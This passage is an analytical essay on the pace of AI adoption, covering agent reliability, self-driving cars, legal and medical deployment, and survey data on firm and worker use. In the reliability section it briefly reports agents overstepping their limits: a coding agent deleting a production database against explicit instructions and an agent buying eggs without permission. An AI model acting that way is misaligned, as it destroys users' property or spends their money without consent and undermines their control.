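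But the personal computer was also cheap compared with a factory, and firms still took many years to reorganise their work around it. If the estimate of $10 or so of total value for each dollar of computer investment is roughly right, hardware and software were only about a tenth of what firms had to build. Making that tenth cheaper or easier to deliver still leaves the rest to be done. A hospital with an excellent AI system still has to decide who checks the system's recommendations, merge records that different departments keep in different formats, and change jobs that people have done for 20 years.

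The comparison with motors may also exaggerate the difficulty. Power was a small part of most factories' costs, so an owner who only replaced his steam engine could not save much and needed a new layout to make large gains. Wages are a far larger expense, and an AI that could do an employee's whole job through the same email account and files could save most of that employee's wage without any redesign. A firm might later find much better ways to organise itself around such systems, but it would not need them for AI to pay.

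Current AI systems seldom work that independently. They usually do part of a job, and someone has to divide up the work, supply missing information and check the result, so a firm has to reorganise to get much benefit. More capable systems should need less of this. The history of the motor is therefore a better guide to AI that assists employees than to AI that could replace them one at a time.

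## Reliability, law and institutions as limits on deployment

An AI that could take over jobs one at a time would spare firms much of the cost of reorganising, but only if managers could trust it to work alone and the law allowed it to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it will take a long time to meet both conditions. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe what limits the speed of each step from the invention of an AI method to the changes it brings to society.

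### From a method to changed institutions

Researchers invent methods more slowly than they could because they concentrate on popular ideas. The AI field, for example, neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on this, because they think AI's effects would be slow even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

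A company that turns a method into a product has to make it dependable and build the rest of the product around it. Social media feeds use general machine-learning models, but engineers still write roughly a million lines of other code to make the feeds work. Much of what an organisation knows is also not written down, so the makers of an AI product for insurers may have to learn from each insurer separately. Exam results are a poor guide to how much of this work remains. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that exam mostly tests legal knowledge, and the work that matters most to lawyers, such as preparing filings, has no single correct answer.

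Once the product exists, its early users have to discover what it does well and where it fails, and they learn at human speed. If mistakes are dangerous, they also have to use it on a small scale first and expand as evidence of safety builds up.

The last step, from scattered use to changes in organisations and laws, requires many people to act together. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious.

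Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI cannot escape such limits by improving its own design is partly a recommendation. In the same guide, from September 2025, they write that many of the limits "are (and should be) external" to AI systems. Some will hold only if people choose to keep them, and a government or company under pressure from rivals might drop them.

Reliability does not fit this description well, because it is a quality of the AI system that better design can improve. But other people's demand for proof of reliability, and the time it takes to collect that proof, are outside the system.

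### Why 99% is not enough

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by itself over many steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake spoils the whole job, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

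These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that the agent never fixes one. If it fixed nine out of ten mistakes, its success rate per step would rise from 99% to 99.9%, and it would finish 90% of 100-step jobs instead of 37%.

The average success rate also doesn't show how an agent fails. Two agents might each process 90 of 100 invoices correctly, but one always fails on the ten in foreign currencies, while the other fails on a different ten every time. A firm can give the foreign-currency invoices to a person and let the first agent handle the rest alone, but someone has to check all 100 of the second agent's invoices.

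In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure these differences. They took four qualities from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but AI agents have no comparable standard. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. A newspaper columnist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought some for $31.43 without his permission.

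A single attempt at a task can be a misleading guide to an agent's reliability. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. The first number tells a developer whether the task is possible, but a bank whose customers each get one attempt needs something closer to the second.

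Rabanser and colleagues tested agents based on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 18 months, on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service. The researchers ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, deliberately made some of the agents' tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. Accuracy rose substantially over the 18 months, but reliability rose only modestly. Scores for outcome consistency, which are highest when an agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task, ranged from 30% to 75%. Most agents coped with server crashes but did much worse when the researchers rephrased a request without changing its meaning. On one of the two benchmarks, most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

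How long this gap will last is uncertain. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a post about the study, argue that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before its unpredictability stops mattering. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before, so they reject a straight-line extrapolation, which by their calculation would put reliability at 100% in three years. On their assumption, going from 90% to 99.999% takes four equally hard steps. If each took 18 months, the total would be six years, a long delay for an AI company but far short of decades.

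The researchers expect the steps to be equally difficult, but this is not one of their findings. They chose their measures before running the experiments, which protects the results from being shaped by what they hoped to find. However, the February study predates most of the models released in 2026, and the version for the ICML conference in July adds only one model.

### The record of self-driving cars

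Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned in a few hours to play chess better than any person by playing against itself. Losing a game did no harm, so AlphaZero could play millions. Carmakers had a similar loop, in which better software let cars drive in harder conditions, which produced better data. But a crash could kill someone, so companies could expand each round of testing only a little beyond the last, and the process took more than two decades.

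The amount of driving needed to prove safety explains part of the delay. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.2 people for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would average three deaths in 250 million miles and have only a 5% chance of causing none. A company that wanted this much evidence that its cars were safer than people would need about 250 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take more than 11 years to cover that distance. A fleet of 2,500 cars driving half the day would take 11 months, but fleets stay small until there is evidence that the cars are safe.

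DARPA, the US military research agency, held its first desert race for driverless cars in 2004, and no vehicle finished. Waymo, the leading American developer, opened rides without a human driver to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By spring 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week, and by that September its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculated that they had been in about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and it has published the crash data behind its estimate.

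Companies that took more risks did worse. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber gave up its self-driving unit two years later. In 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of Waymo's commercial success to safety. Four companies (Waymo, Uber, Cruise and Tesla) are too few to prove this, but regulators' decisions did stop Cruise.

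This history supports a long delay before wide use, but not a slow spread afterwards. Once Waymo had enough evidence, its paid rides grew from about 10,000 a week in 2023 to about 250,000 a week two years later. An office agent may need much less evidence than a self-driving car, because a person can usually correct a mistaken invoice. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even errors in booking travel or answering customers are too damaging for companies to let agents learn freely from them.

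### Lawyers and their opponents

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes three obstacles to automating legal work that better models would not remove, even though such work consists largely of text and might seem much easier to automate than driving.

American states prohibit people without a law licence from applying the law to someone else's circumstances, and some treat it as a felony. More than 70% of people sued over debts lose because they never respond. Responding is not complicated, and New York has a form with boxes for defendants to tick, but one of them is for "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form and went to court to protect them from prosecution. A federal judge sided with Upsolve, but an appeals court threw out his order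 because he had applied the wrong constitutional test. A company that offered the same help through an AI tool would face the same uncertainty. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, has faced lawsuits over unlicensed practice in at least four states since 2011. Most states also restrict who may share in legal fees, which keeps out large businesses that could offer simple services cheaply.

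The next obstacle is that lawyers work against other lawyers. Suppose each side in a lawsuit files three motions at $10,000 each, spending $60,000 between them. If AI halves the cost of a motion and both sides respond by filing six, they still spend $60,000, and neither has improved its chances. Curl and colleagues think something like this happened when documents became digital. Lawyers could search records more easily, but there were far more records to search, and each side could run up the other's costs by demanding too many documents or handing over too many. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties produced more than 1,000 pages for every page they showed at trial.

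The last obstacle is how fast people can read and decide. If AI leads to many more filings, judges will have to spend longer on each dispute or leave more of the work to assistants. Someone who signs a contract also needs time to understand it, even if an AI wrote it in seconds.

The three obstacles have different implications for timing. Licensing rules can delay adoption, but they mostly bind people who offer legal help, so a defendant who doesn't understand "laches" can already ask a general-purpose chatbot. Competition between lawyers should speed adoption, because a firm that refuses to use AI will lose to one that uses it. AI might therefore write most legal documents within a few years while clients pay as much as before. In that case, AI would be widely used but its expected benefit would be delayed. Work without an opponent, such as estate planning, should avoid this problem. Curl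 and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on the cost of digital documents is limited. Their figures show large companies' litigation costs rising from $66 million to $115 million per company, but the data end in 2008 and cannot isolate the cause.

### Software engineers

Software engineers face few licensing rules and adopted AI exceptionally quickly, so their work is a good place to look for other obstacles to deployment. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide that work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the team has tested and can take responsibility for. AI has greatly reduced the time spent writing code, which earlier studies had put at 9% to 61% of developers' time. They argue that the other two parts will resist automation however capable AI becomes.

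In a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, AI agents increased the number of lines written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%. In another dataset, only 44% of the code that agents wrote remained in the version developers finally saved. Code that users accepted without review introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The developers in that dataset had volunteered to share their records, so they may not be typical.

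Employment has so far held up. New York requires companies announcing mass layoffs to disclose whether automation was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said that it was, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to disclose it, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider layoffs the wrong measure, since employers can hire fewer people instead. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that continued for five years, there would be about 14% fewer engineers than otherwise. The economists could not count the self-employed, some of whom may have left their jobs to start businesses with the help of AI.

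The profession has also survived a similar change before. DeLong notes in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development* that the United States had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995. By 2025 it had only 250,000, but it had 2.25 million software developers, who take on more of the decisions and delivery.

These figures support the claim that writing code was never most of the job, but they don't support the "and won't" in the title. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will take over more decisions as it improves. They expect people to move on to harder ones, because a decision that anyone can hand to an AI no longer gives a company an advantage. People can do this only while they make some important decisions better than AI does, so the argument still depends on the limits of AI. The need for someone to be accountable is a more durable obstacle, but it does not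 always require a person to check each action. Waymo, for example, takes responsibility for its cars without having anyone approve their turns.

### Notes and diagnoses

Regulators can authorise a medical product that then reaches few patients. By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. In a study of one of Sweden's largest hospitals, Apell, Eriksson and colleagues compared the AI devices approved for sale in Europe with the accounts of 14 experts. They found that uptake had been slow and few applications had reached clinical practice.

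Payment rules are one reason hospitals may be slow to adopt AI. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu, in a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, explain that hospitals paid a fee for each procedure can lose money on an AI system that makes some procedures unnecessary. The same system can pay for itself where insurers reward good results. Hospitals also have to keep checking a system after they install it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises them to compare its performance with the seller's claims, investigate errors and train staff to report suspicious results. A more accurate system would not by itself change how insurers pay, but it might persuade them to change their rules sooner.

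Regulation did not delay every risky use. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, 170 hospitals and other care providers have used a tool from the records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did not need the regulator's approval. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients and found that it missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases. Hospitals had adopted it before anyone outside the company had good evidence that it worked. This weakens the view that dangerous uses wait for proof, though the tool only raised an alarm and left the treatment to doctors.

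Doctors' use of AI shows a clearer division between safe and risky tasks. In the American Medical Association's survey, the share of doctors using AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. Much of this was for paperwork such as transcribing dictated notes, which the doctor can read and correct. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12%. Even a second opinion is fairly safe, because doctors who form their own view first can use an unreliable adviser to catch errors. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute doctors' caution to malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of devices. But the models of 2024 were also much worse at diagnosis than today's, so the survey doesn't show how much of the caution came from these rules and how much from reasonable doubts about the technology.

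### What could prove the thesis wrong

Slow progress in driving, law and medicine fits Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, but it is harder to say what would contradict it. They admit that the thesis strikes many readers as "almost tautological" and call it a very weak claim. They decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, and they doubt that people would necessarily recognise AGI even after someone had built it. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that they claim to state a worldview instead of defending a proposition, and then defend propositions anyway.

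Their position on self-improving AI has also become more cautious. In 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though they conceded in a footnote that such self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. With that exception, a sudden transformation would not refute the framework, only mark the point where it stopped applying. But he also made a claim that could be proved false, that no achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

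Critics can test the specific claims even if the general framework can be made to fit any outcome. The claim that institutions adapt slowly would be wrong if, within two years of a much better model appearing, most large insurers let it settle claims without a human signature and hospitals let it make diagnoses. If agents became reliable as quickly as they became accurate, the gap between capability and reliability would have closed. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their set of agent tests into an early warning system for such changes. Less than two years is too little time to refute a prediction about decades completely or to give it much support.

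### Forecasting and persuasion

More specifically, they predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interest. They think people are already close to the best possible performance in most work, unlike in chess, which rewards fast calculation.

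Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

where lower is better. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, even a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21. Someone who says 80% expects 0.22, so a superintelligent rival could improve on that forecast by only 0.01.

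The calculation uses 70% as a fact about the election, but that probability depends on what the forecaster knows. A system that could read every local newspaper and correct every biased poll might reasonably put the chance at 95%, which would reduce the unavoidable part of the score to 0.05. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that better data reduces the unavoidable part, but they think a trained team with ordinary statistical tools could use nearly all of that data.

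Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to expect them to be near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they are comparing AI with people who have training and tools, not with unaided brains. The comparison is sensible but needs a strict rule about which tools are allowed. If the human team may consult the best AI model, the AI is unlikely to beat it by much, and the prediction becomes almost impossible to refute.

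In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, were still ahead of every language model on its ForecastBench test. Their Brier score was 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). The institute extrapolated that models would catch up around the end of 2026, with a wide margin of error. Many of the questions concern share prices and other statistics, so even a clear win for models on this test would not settle whether they are better than people at predicting elections or wars. A tie would not refute the prediction either, since it says only that AI will not be meaningfully better. But models have been improving steadily on this test, and the prediction would fail if that continued.

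The prediction about persuasion is harder to test because it covers only people who act against their own interest. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an experiment in which an AI tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. They dismiss it because people often give willingly, and a donor may not see the gift as against her own interest. By that standard, an AI that raised far more money than professional fundraisers would cast doubt on the idea that people are already close to the limit of persuasion, but it would not refute the exact prediction. A direct test would require researchers to talk people into doing themselves real harm, which no ethics board should approve. Fraud victims' losses may be the nearest substitute, if investigators can establish whether an AI or a person persuaded the victims.

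## How widely and deeply AI is used

By autumn 2026, about a quarter of American firms reported using AI in the previous two weeks. About 40% of American workers used it at work, but for only about 5% of all the hours Americans worked. People who think AI is spreading fast usually cite the number of users, while Narayanan and Kapoor, who think it is spreading slowly, look at how much those users do with it.

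### Surveys of firms and workers

The US Census Bureau surveys a sample of 1.2 million businesses, sending questions to 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each firm answers about once every 12 weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether the business had used AI in "producing goods or services". An accountant who used a chatbot only to write emails could reasonably say no. The Bureau then changed the question to ask about AI use in "any of its business functions". *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 10% of firms said yes to the old question in late October. Weeks later, 17.3% said yes to the new one. Hardly any of that jump can be real growth, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

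On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the Bureau's data as copied in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison's averages of the six latest surveys are 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% for those with five to nine.

In October the Bureau had to change the wording again, because a presidential order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents. The share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* notes that nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase. The share answering yes fell to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%.

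The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey people instead of firms. In August 2026, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, and 40.5% of those with jobs used it for work, according to their results in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Many people use AI only occasionally. In a Gallup poll summarised in WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026), half of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 13% used it daily. A European Central Bank survey reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* found that 44% of eurozone workers used AI at least weekly in August 2026 and about 18% used it daily.

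Executives give the highest figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census Bureau's survey and the worker survey with the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of senior business leaders. The table adds a figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. All five figures are for November 2025 to January 2026.

| Measure | Share |
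|---|---|
| Firms that had used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% |
| The same, counting each firm in proportion to its employees | 32% |
| Workers who used generative AI for work | 41% |
| Firms that used language models, according to executives, in proportion to employees | 54% |
| Firms that used any AI, according to executives, in proportion to employees | 78% |

### Why the figures differ

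Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ 27% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Combining these shares with the autumn 2026 adoption rates for each firm size implies that about 23% of firms use AI, but about 34% of workers are employed at a firm that uses it.

Allen thinks differences in firm size explain a considerable share of the gap between the Census Bureau's figure and the executives'. But weighting firms by number of employees raises the Bureau's figure only from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of a 60-point gap. The rest probably comes from what each survey asks and who answers. The Bureau asks only about use in the last two weeks, and its respondents may still assume, as they did under the old wording, that the question means substantial use. Executives may know about projects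 that other staff don't, and may feel pressure to report that their company uses AI.

More workers use AI than work at firms that report using it. If every employee at those firms used AI, they would account for 32% of workers, leaving 9% who used it at firms that reported no use. The 9% is approximate because the samples don't match exactly. A paralegal who pastes a paragraph into a free chatbot counts as a user in a survey of workers, but her firm can truthfully answer that it does not use AI. The worker surveys are therefore a better measure of how familiar people are with AI, while the Census Bureau's survey is better for judging whether organisations have made it part of their business.

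Payment records give another high figure. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service by September 2026. The data appear to come from Ramp, a financial technology company, and so describe its customers. These customers are probably unusually keen adopters, because a representative sample would be very unlikely to show twice as many firms paying for AI as using it.

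### The slowdown of late 2025

In November 2025 AI adoption seemed to have stalled. An article in Mint used firms' answers to the Census Bureau's old question, weighted by number of employees, to estimate that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. The drop was sharpest at the largest firms. In a survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford University and his colleagues, the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. Daily use at work in Bick and colleagues' survey had risen only from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year. Ramp's figure had jumped to 40% in early 2025 and then levelled off.

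The article suggested that firms were delaying investment because of trade wars and uncertain interest rates, that middle managers who feared for their jobs were quietly winding down AI projects, or that early users had been disappointed. The possible slowdown worried investors because technology companies were expected to spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030. JPMorgan Chase estimated that the companies would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify the spending, compared with about $50 billion at the time. Revenue would have to grow by about 67% a year for five years to reach $650 billion.

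Adoption by firms then picked up. The Census Bureau's new series rose by seven percentage points in under 11 months. Among firms with at least 250 employees, where AI use had seemed to be falling, the share using it rose from about 30% in early 2026 to about 40% in October. Ramp's figure rose above half. The Bureau changed its question just after the reported drop, so we cannot tell from its data how long the drop lasted or whether it was more than noise.

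The evidence from workers is less clear. Allen notes that the share using generative AI at work grew faster in the quarter to November 2025 than in any earlier quarter of Bick and colleagues' survey, while people were discussing a slowdown. It reached 45% in May 2026, according to Exame's *Pesquisa do Fed mostra que uso de IA generativa no trabalho subiu* (2026), but the tracker's figure for August is 40.5%. Sampling error or a difference in how the two sources measure use may explain the drop. Earlier figures also imply a smaller dip, from 33% to 31%, between August and November 2024. But unless the latest August figure is an outlier, the share of workers using AI was no higher than nine months earlier, even though more firms reported using it.

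### How long until 90% of firms use AI?

The Census Bureau's figure for AI adoption rose from about 18% in mid-December 2025 to about 22% in early August 2026. If adoption follows the logistic curve that fitted the spread of hybrid corn, these two readings and an assumed ceiling are enough to estimate when it will reach 90%.

If AI adoption follows a logistic curve and all firms eventually use AI, 90% of firms would be using it in late 2035. On such a curve, the natural logarithm of the share of firms that use AI divided by the share that don't rises at a constant rate. It rose from ln(0.18/0.82), or −1.52, when 18% of firms used AI to −1.27 in August, when 22% did. That is an increase of 0.25 in eight months, or about 0.376 a year. At 90% the logarithm is 2.20, which is 3.46 above the August level, and a rise of that size would take about 9.2 years at the same rate.

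The table repeats the calculation with other readings from the same series, and once with a lower ceiling.

| Readings | Assumed ceiling | Years from the last reading to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 18% to 22%, December 2025 to August 2026 | 100% of firms | 9.2 |
| The same readings before rounding, 17.8% to 22.4% | 100% of firms | 7.8 |
| 17.3% to 24.6%, November 2025 to October 2026 | 100% of firms | 6.6 |
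| 18.9% to 19.5%, late January to early May 2026 | 100% of firms | 25 |
| 17.3% to 24.6%, November 2025 to October 2026 | 60% of firms | 4.2 |

Rounding the readings to whole numbers changes the predicted wait by more than a year. The calculation would have given 25 years in May 2026 using the readings since January, but less than seven in October using the whole series. Such early data also cannot rule out a ceiling of 60%, in which case adoption would be nearly complete in about four years, but at only 54% of firms. On a single logistic curve, the logarithm used in the calculation would rise at a constant rate, but it rose by about 0.39 a year before mid-April 2026 and about 0.61 a year afterward.

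Firms' plans give a shorter-term but more reliable forecast. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months. A paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reported by TechInformed, found that over 20% expected this in the last quarter of 2025 and just over 21% were using AI by the second quarter of 2026. By October, the share using AI was above the top of the range firms had predicted in the spring.

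Even if 90% of firms used AI by 2033 or 2035, that would only mean that someone at each of those firms had used it for something in the previous two weeks.

### Is AI spreading unusually fast?

Appel and colleagues at Anthropic call the speed of AI adoption "unprecedented", but Narayanan and Kapoor say they completely disagree. Part of the dispute is about which technology to compare AI with and what date to measure from.

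Bick, Blandin and Deming measure each technology's adoption from the launch of its first mass-market product. They count from 1981 for personal computers (PCs) and from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for generative AI. By late 2024, AI use at work had grown as fast as PC use had, and overall use, at work and at home, had grown faster than that of either PCs or the internet. AI's lead has since grown. According to their tracker, it reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time PCs took. If AI reached that share in spring 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, PCs took more than ten years.

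An earlier starting date would make both the PC and AI look slower, since hobbyists could buy personal computers in the 1970s and firms used machine learning long before ChatGPT. Starting from the first mass-market product is sensible for comparing how quickly people adopt something they can easily get, but it gives AI an advantage. An early PC cost more than a thousand dollars, while ChatGPT was a free website for people who already had a computer and an internet connection.

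*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* objects to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Early growth was harder for those services because Instagram was of little use until a person's friends joined, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix required a subscription. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the chart stops after two months, when most users were curious early adopters. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users.

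They also explain why adoption might feel faster than it is. People who got the internet in the 1990s had often used it at work or at a friend's house first, and they learned more about it as connections became cheaper and more websites appeared. With AI, each new capability reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it, even if they usually decide not to.

Their main objection is that a count of users measures how many people have tried AI, but not how long they use it or what for. By that count, AI has clearly spread faster than the PC did. To show that depth of use has grown no faster for AI, they would need to know what share of work people did on PCs in 1985, but neither their guide nor Appel and colleagues give that figure. The evidence therefore supports an unusually fast start, but doesn't settle whether heavy use is developing faster or slower than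 it did for earlier technologies.

### How much of the work involves AI

In August 2026, American workers used generative AI for 5.3% of all working hours, according to Bick and colleagues' tracker. If users work the same hours as everyone else, the average user spends about 13% of their working time using AI, or five hours in a 40-hour week. In late 2024, the same economists estimated AI's share of all working hours at between 1% and 5%.

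Surveys also ask users how much longer their work would have taken without AI. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* shows that the estimated saving grew from 1.6% of all working hours in early 2025 to 2.2% in early 2026. It was 2.1% in August, so it did not grow further over the spring and summer. These are workers' own estimates, and hours saved are not the same as extra output.

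*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of the firms used AI and that more than two-thirds of executives used it regularly, but for only 1.5 hours a week on average.

#### Differences between workers with the same tasks

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes current adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the same title (2026). But the share reaches half in only 40% of occupations and for fewer than 3% of individual tasks. Programmers, public relations specialists and financial advisers are among the heaviest users, with adoption of about 80% or more.

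For almost any task, then, most people who do it still do it without AI, even when others have found AI useful for it. Model quality cannot fully explain this, because both groups can use the same models. Employers' rules, or details of the work that a survey misses, could explain some of the difference. Experience also seems to matter, since people who had used AI for at least six months tended to use it for more tasks. If the rest mainly lack practice, use could deepen considerably without better models, though only as quickly as people learn. Better models might help people learn faster if they took less skill to use.

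#### Integration into firms

Yu and colleagues looked for signs of AI use in the annual reports that large American companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The law prohibits misleading statements in these reports, which should discourage companies from exaggerating. The researchers extracted every paragraph that mentioned AI and had a language model score each company from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI is central to the company's strategy and embedded across its operations). A company that was only testing AI, or used it without emphasising any financial effect, scored 2 or 3.

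In 2025, 11% of S&P 500 companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, which means they used AI in production and expected savings or revenue from it. The combined share was 5% in 2022. About two-thirds of the companies that scored 5 were technology companies, and only about 4% of other companies scored that high. Many of those technology companies sell AI, so their high scores are weaker evidence of how AI spreads to the customers who buy it. The method could also miss real use, because a bank whose staff rely on AI every day might have no reason to mention it in an annual report and would then score 1.

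Small firms show a similar gap. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. People who choose to attend a business course are probably more ambitious than most owners, so both figures may be too high for small firms in general. Respondents' use of AI is becoming more varied, however. Among those who use it, the share using it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, while the share using it to write marketing material fell.

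Use is growing much faster among companies that have bought AI for their staff. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, found that the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and fourfold among existing customers. Staff in many departments and at every level used the tool, and early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. The amount of work done with it may have grown less than the amount of text, because a newer model may write a longer answer to the same question.

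#### Handing over whole tasks

People can spend the same amount of time with a chatbot but hand over very different amounts of work, such as improving an opening sentence or writing a whole report. Appel and colleagues tried to measure this difference in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The share of conversations in which people gave Claude a complete task, with little discussion, rose from 27% around the start of 2025 to 39% in August 2025. Requests to write new code became more common and requests to fix errors less common, which suggests that people were getting usable results more often. The arrival of many new users with different habits could also explain part of the change.

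Companies can also connect Claude directly to their own software, so that the software sends Claude work without anyone typing a message. In 77% of this use, Claude completed tasks instead of collaborating on them, compared with about half of ordinary conversations. Cost did not seem to matter much, since the most common tasks tended to be more expensive. For complex work, firms had to supply Claude with the right background information, and Appel and colleagues think some would first have to spend heavily on modernising their data and reorganising.

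Intensity of use varies greatly between countries. In August 2025, use of Claude per working-age person was about 4.6 times the world average in Singapore, 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. These figures cover only Claude, and people in some countries may prefer its competitors. But the pattern resembles that of earlier technologies. Newer technologies reached poor countries with less delay than older ones had, but the gap in how much people used them did not close.

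### After the 1% figure

Narayanan and Kapoor's most striking example of shallow use is that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose a "thinking" model on any given day. That figure dates from before GPT-5 began to select such models automatically.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December 2026, provides newer figures for business customers. By November, the number of weekly requests that each active user sent to OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models had risen to 3.5 times its April level, while requests to all models had risen to 1.4 times theirs. The advanced models' share of requests therefore grew 2.5-fold. OpenAI released three new families of models during this period, so it appears that many people started using the new models within months.

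These figures aren't directly comparable with the 1%. OpenAI now counts requests instead of people, so a few heavy users could produce much of the growth. The data also cover only business users, who are more likely to need advanced models than people asking everyday questions. And OpenAI reports the growth but not the starting share, so a rise from 2% of requests to 5% would fit the data as well as a rise from 20% to 50%. Still, the 1% figure no longer fairly describes how people use reasoning models.

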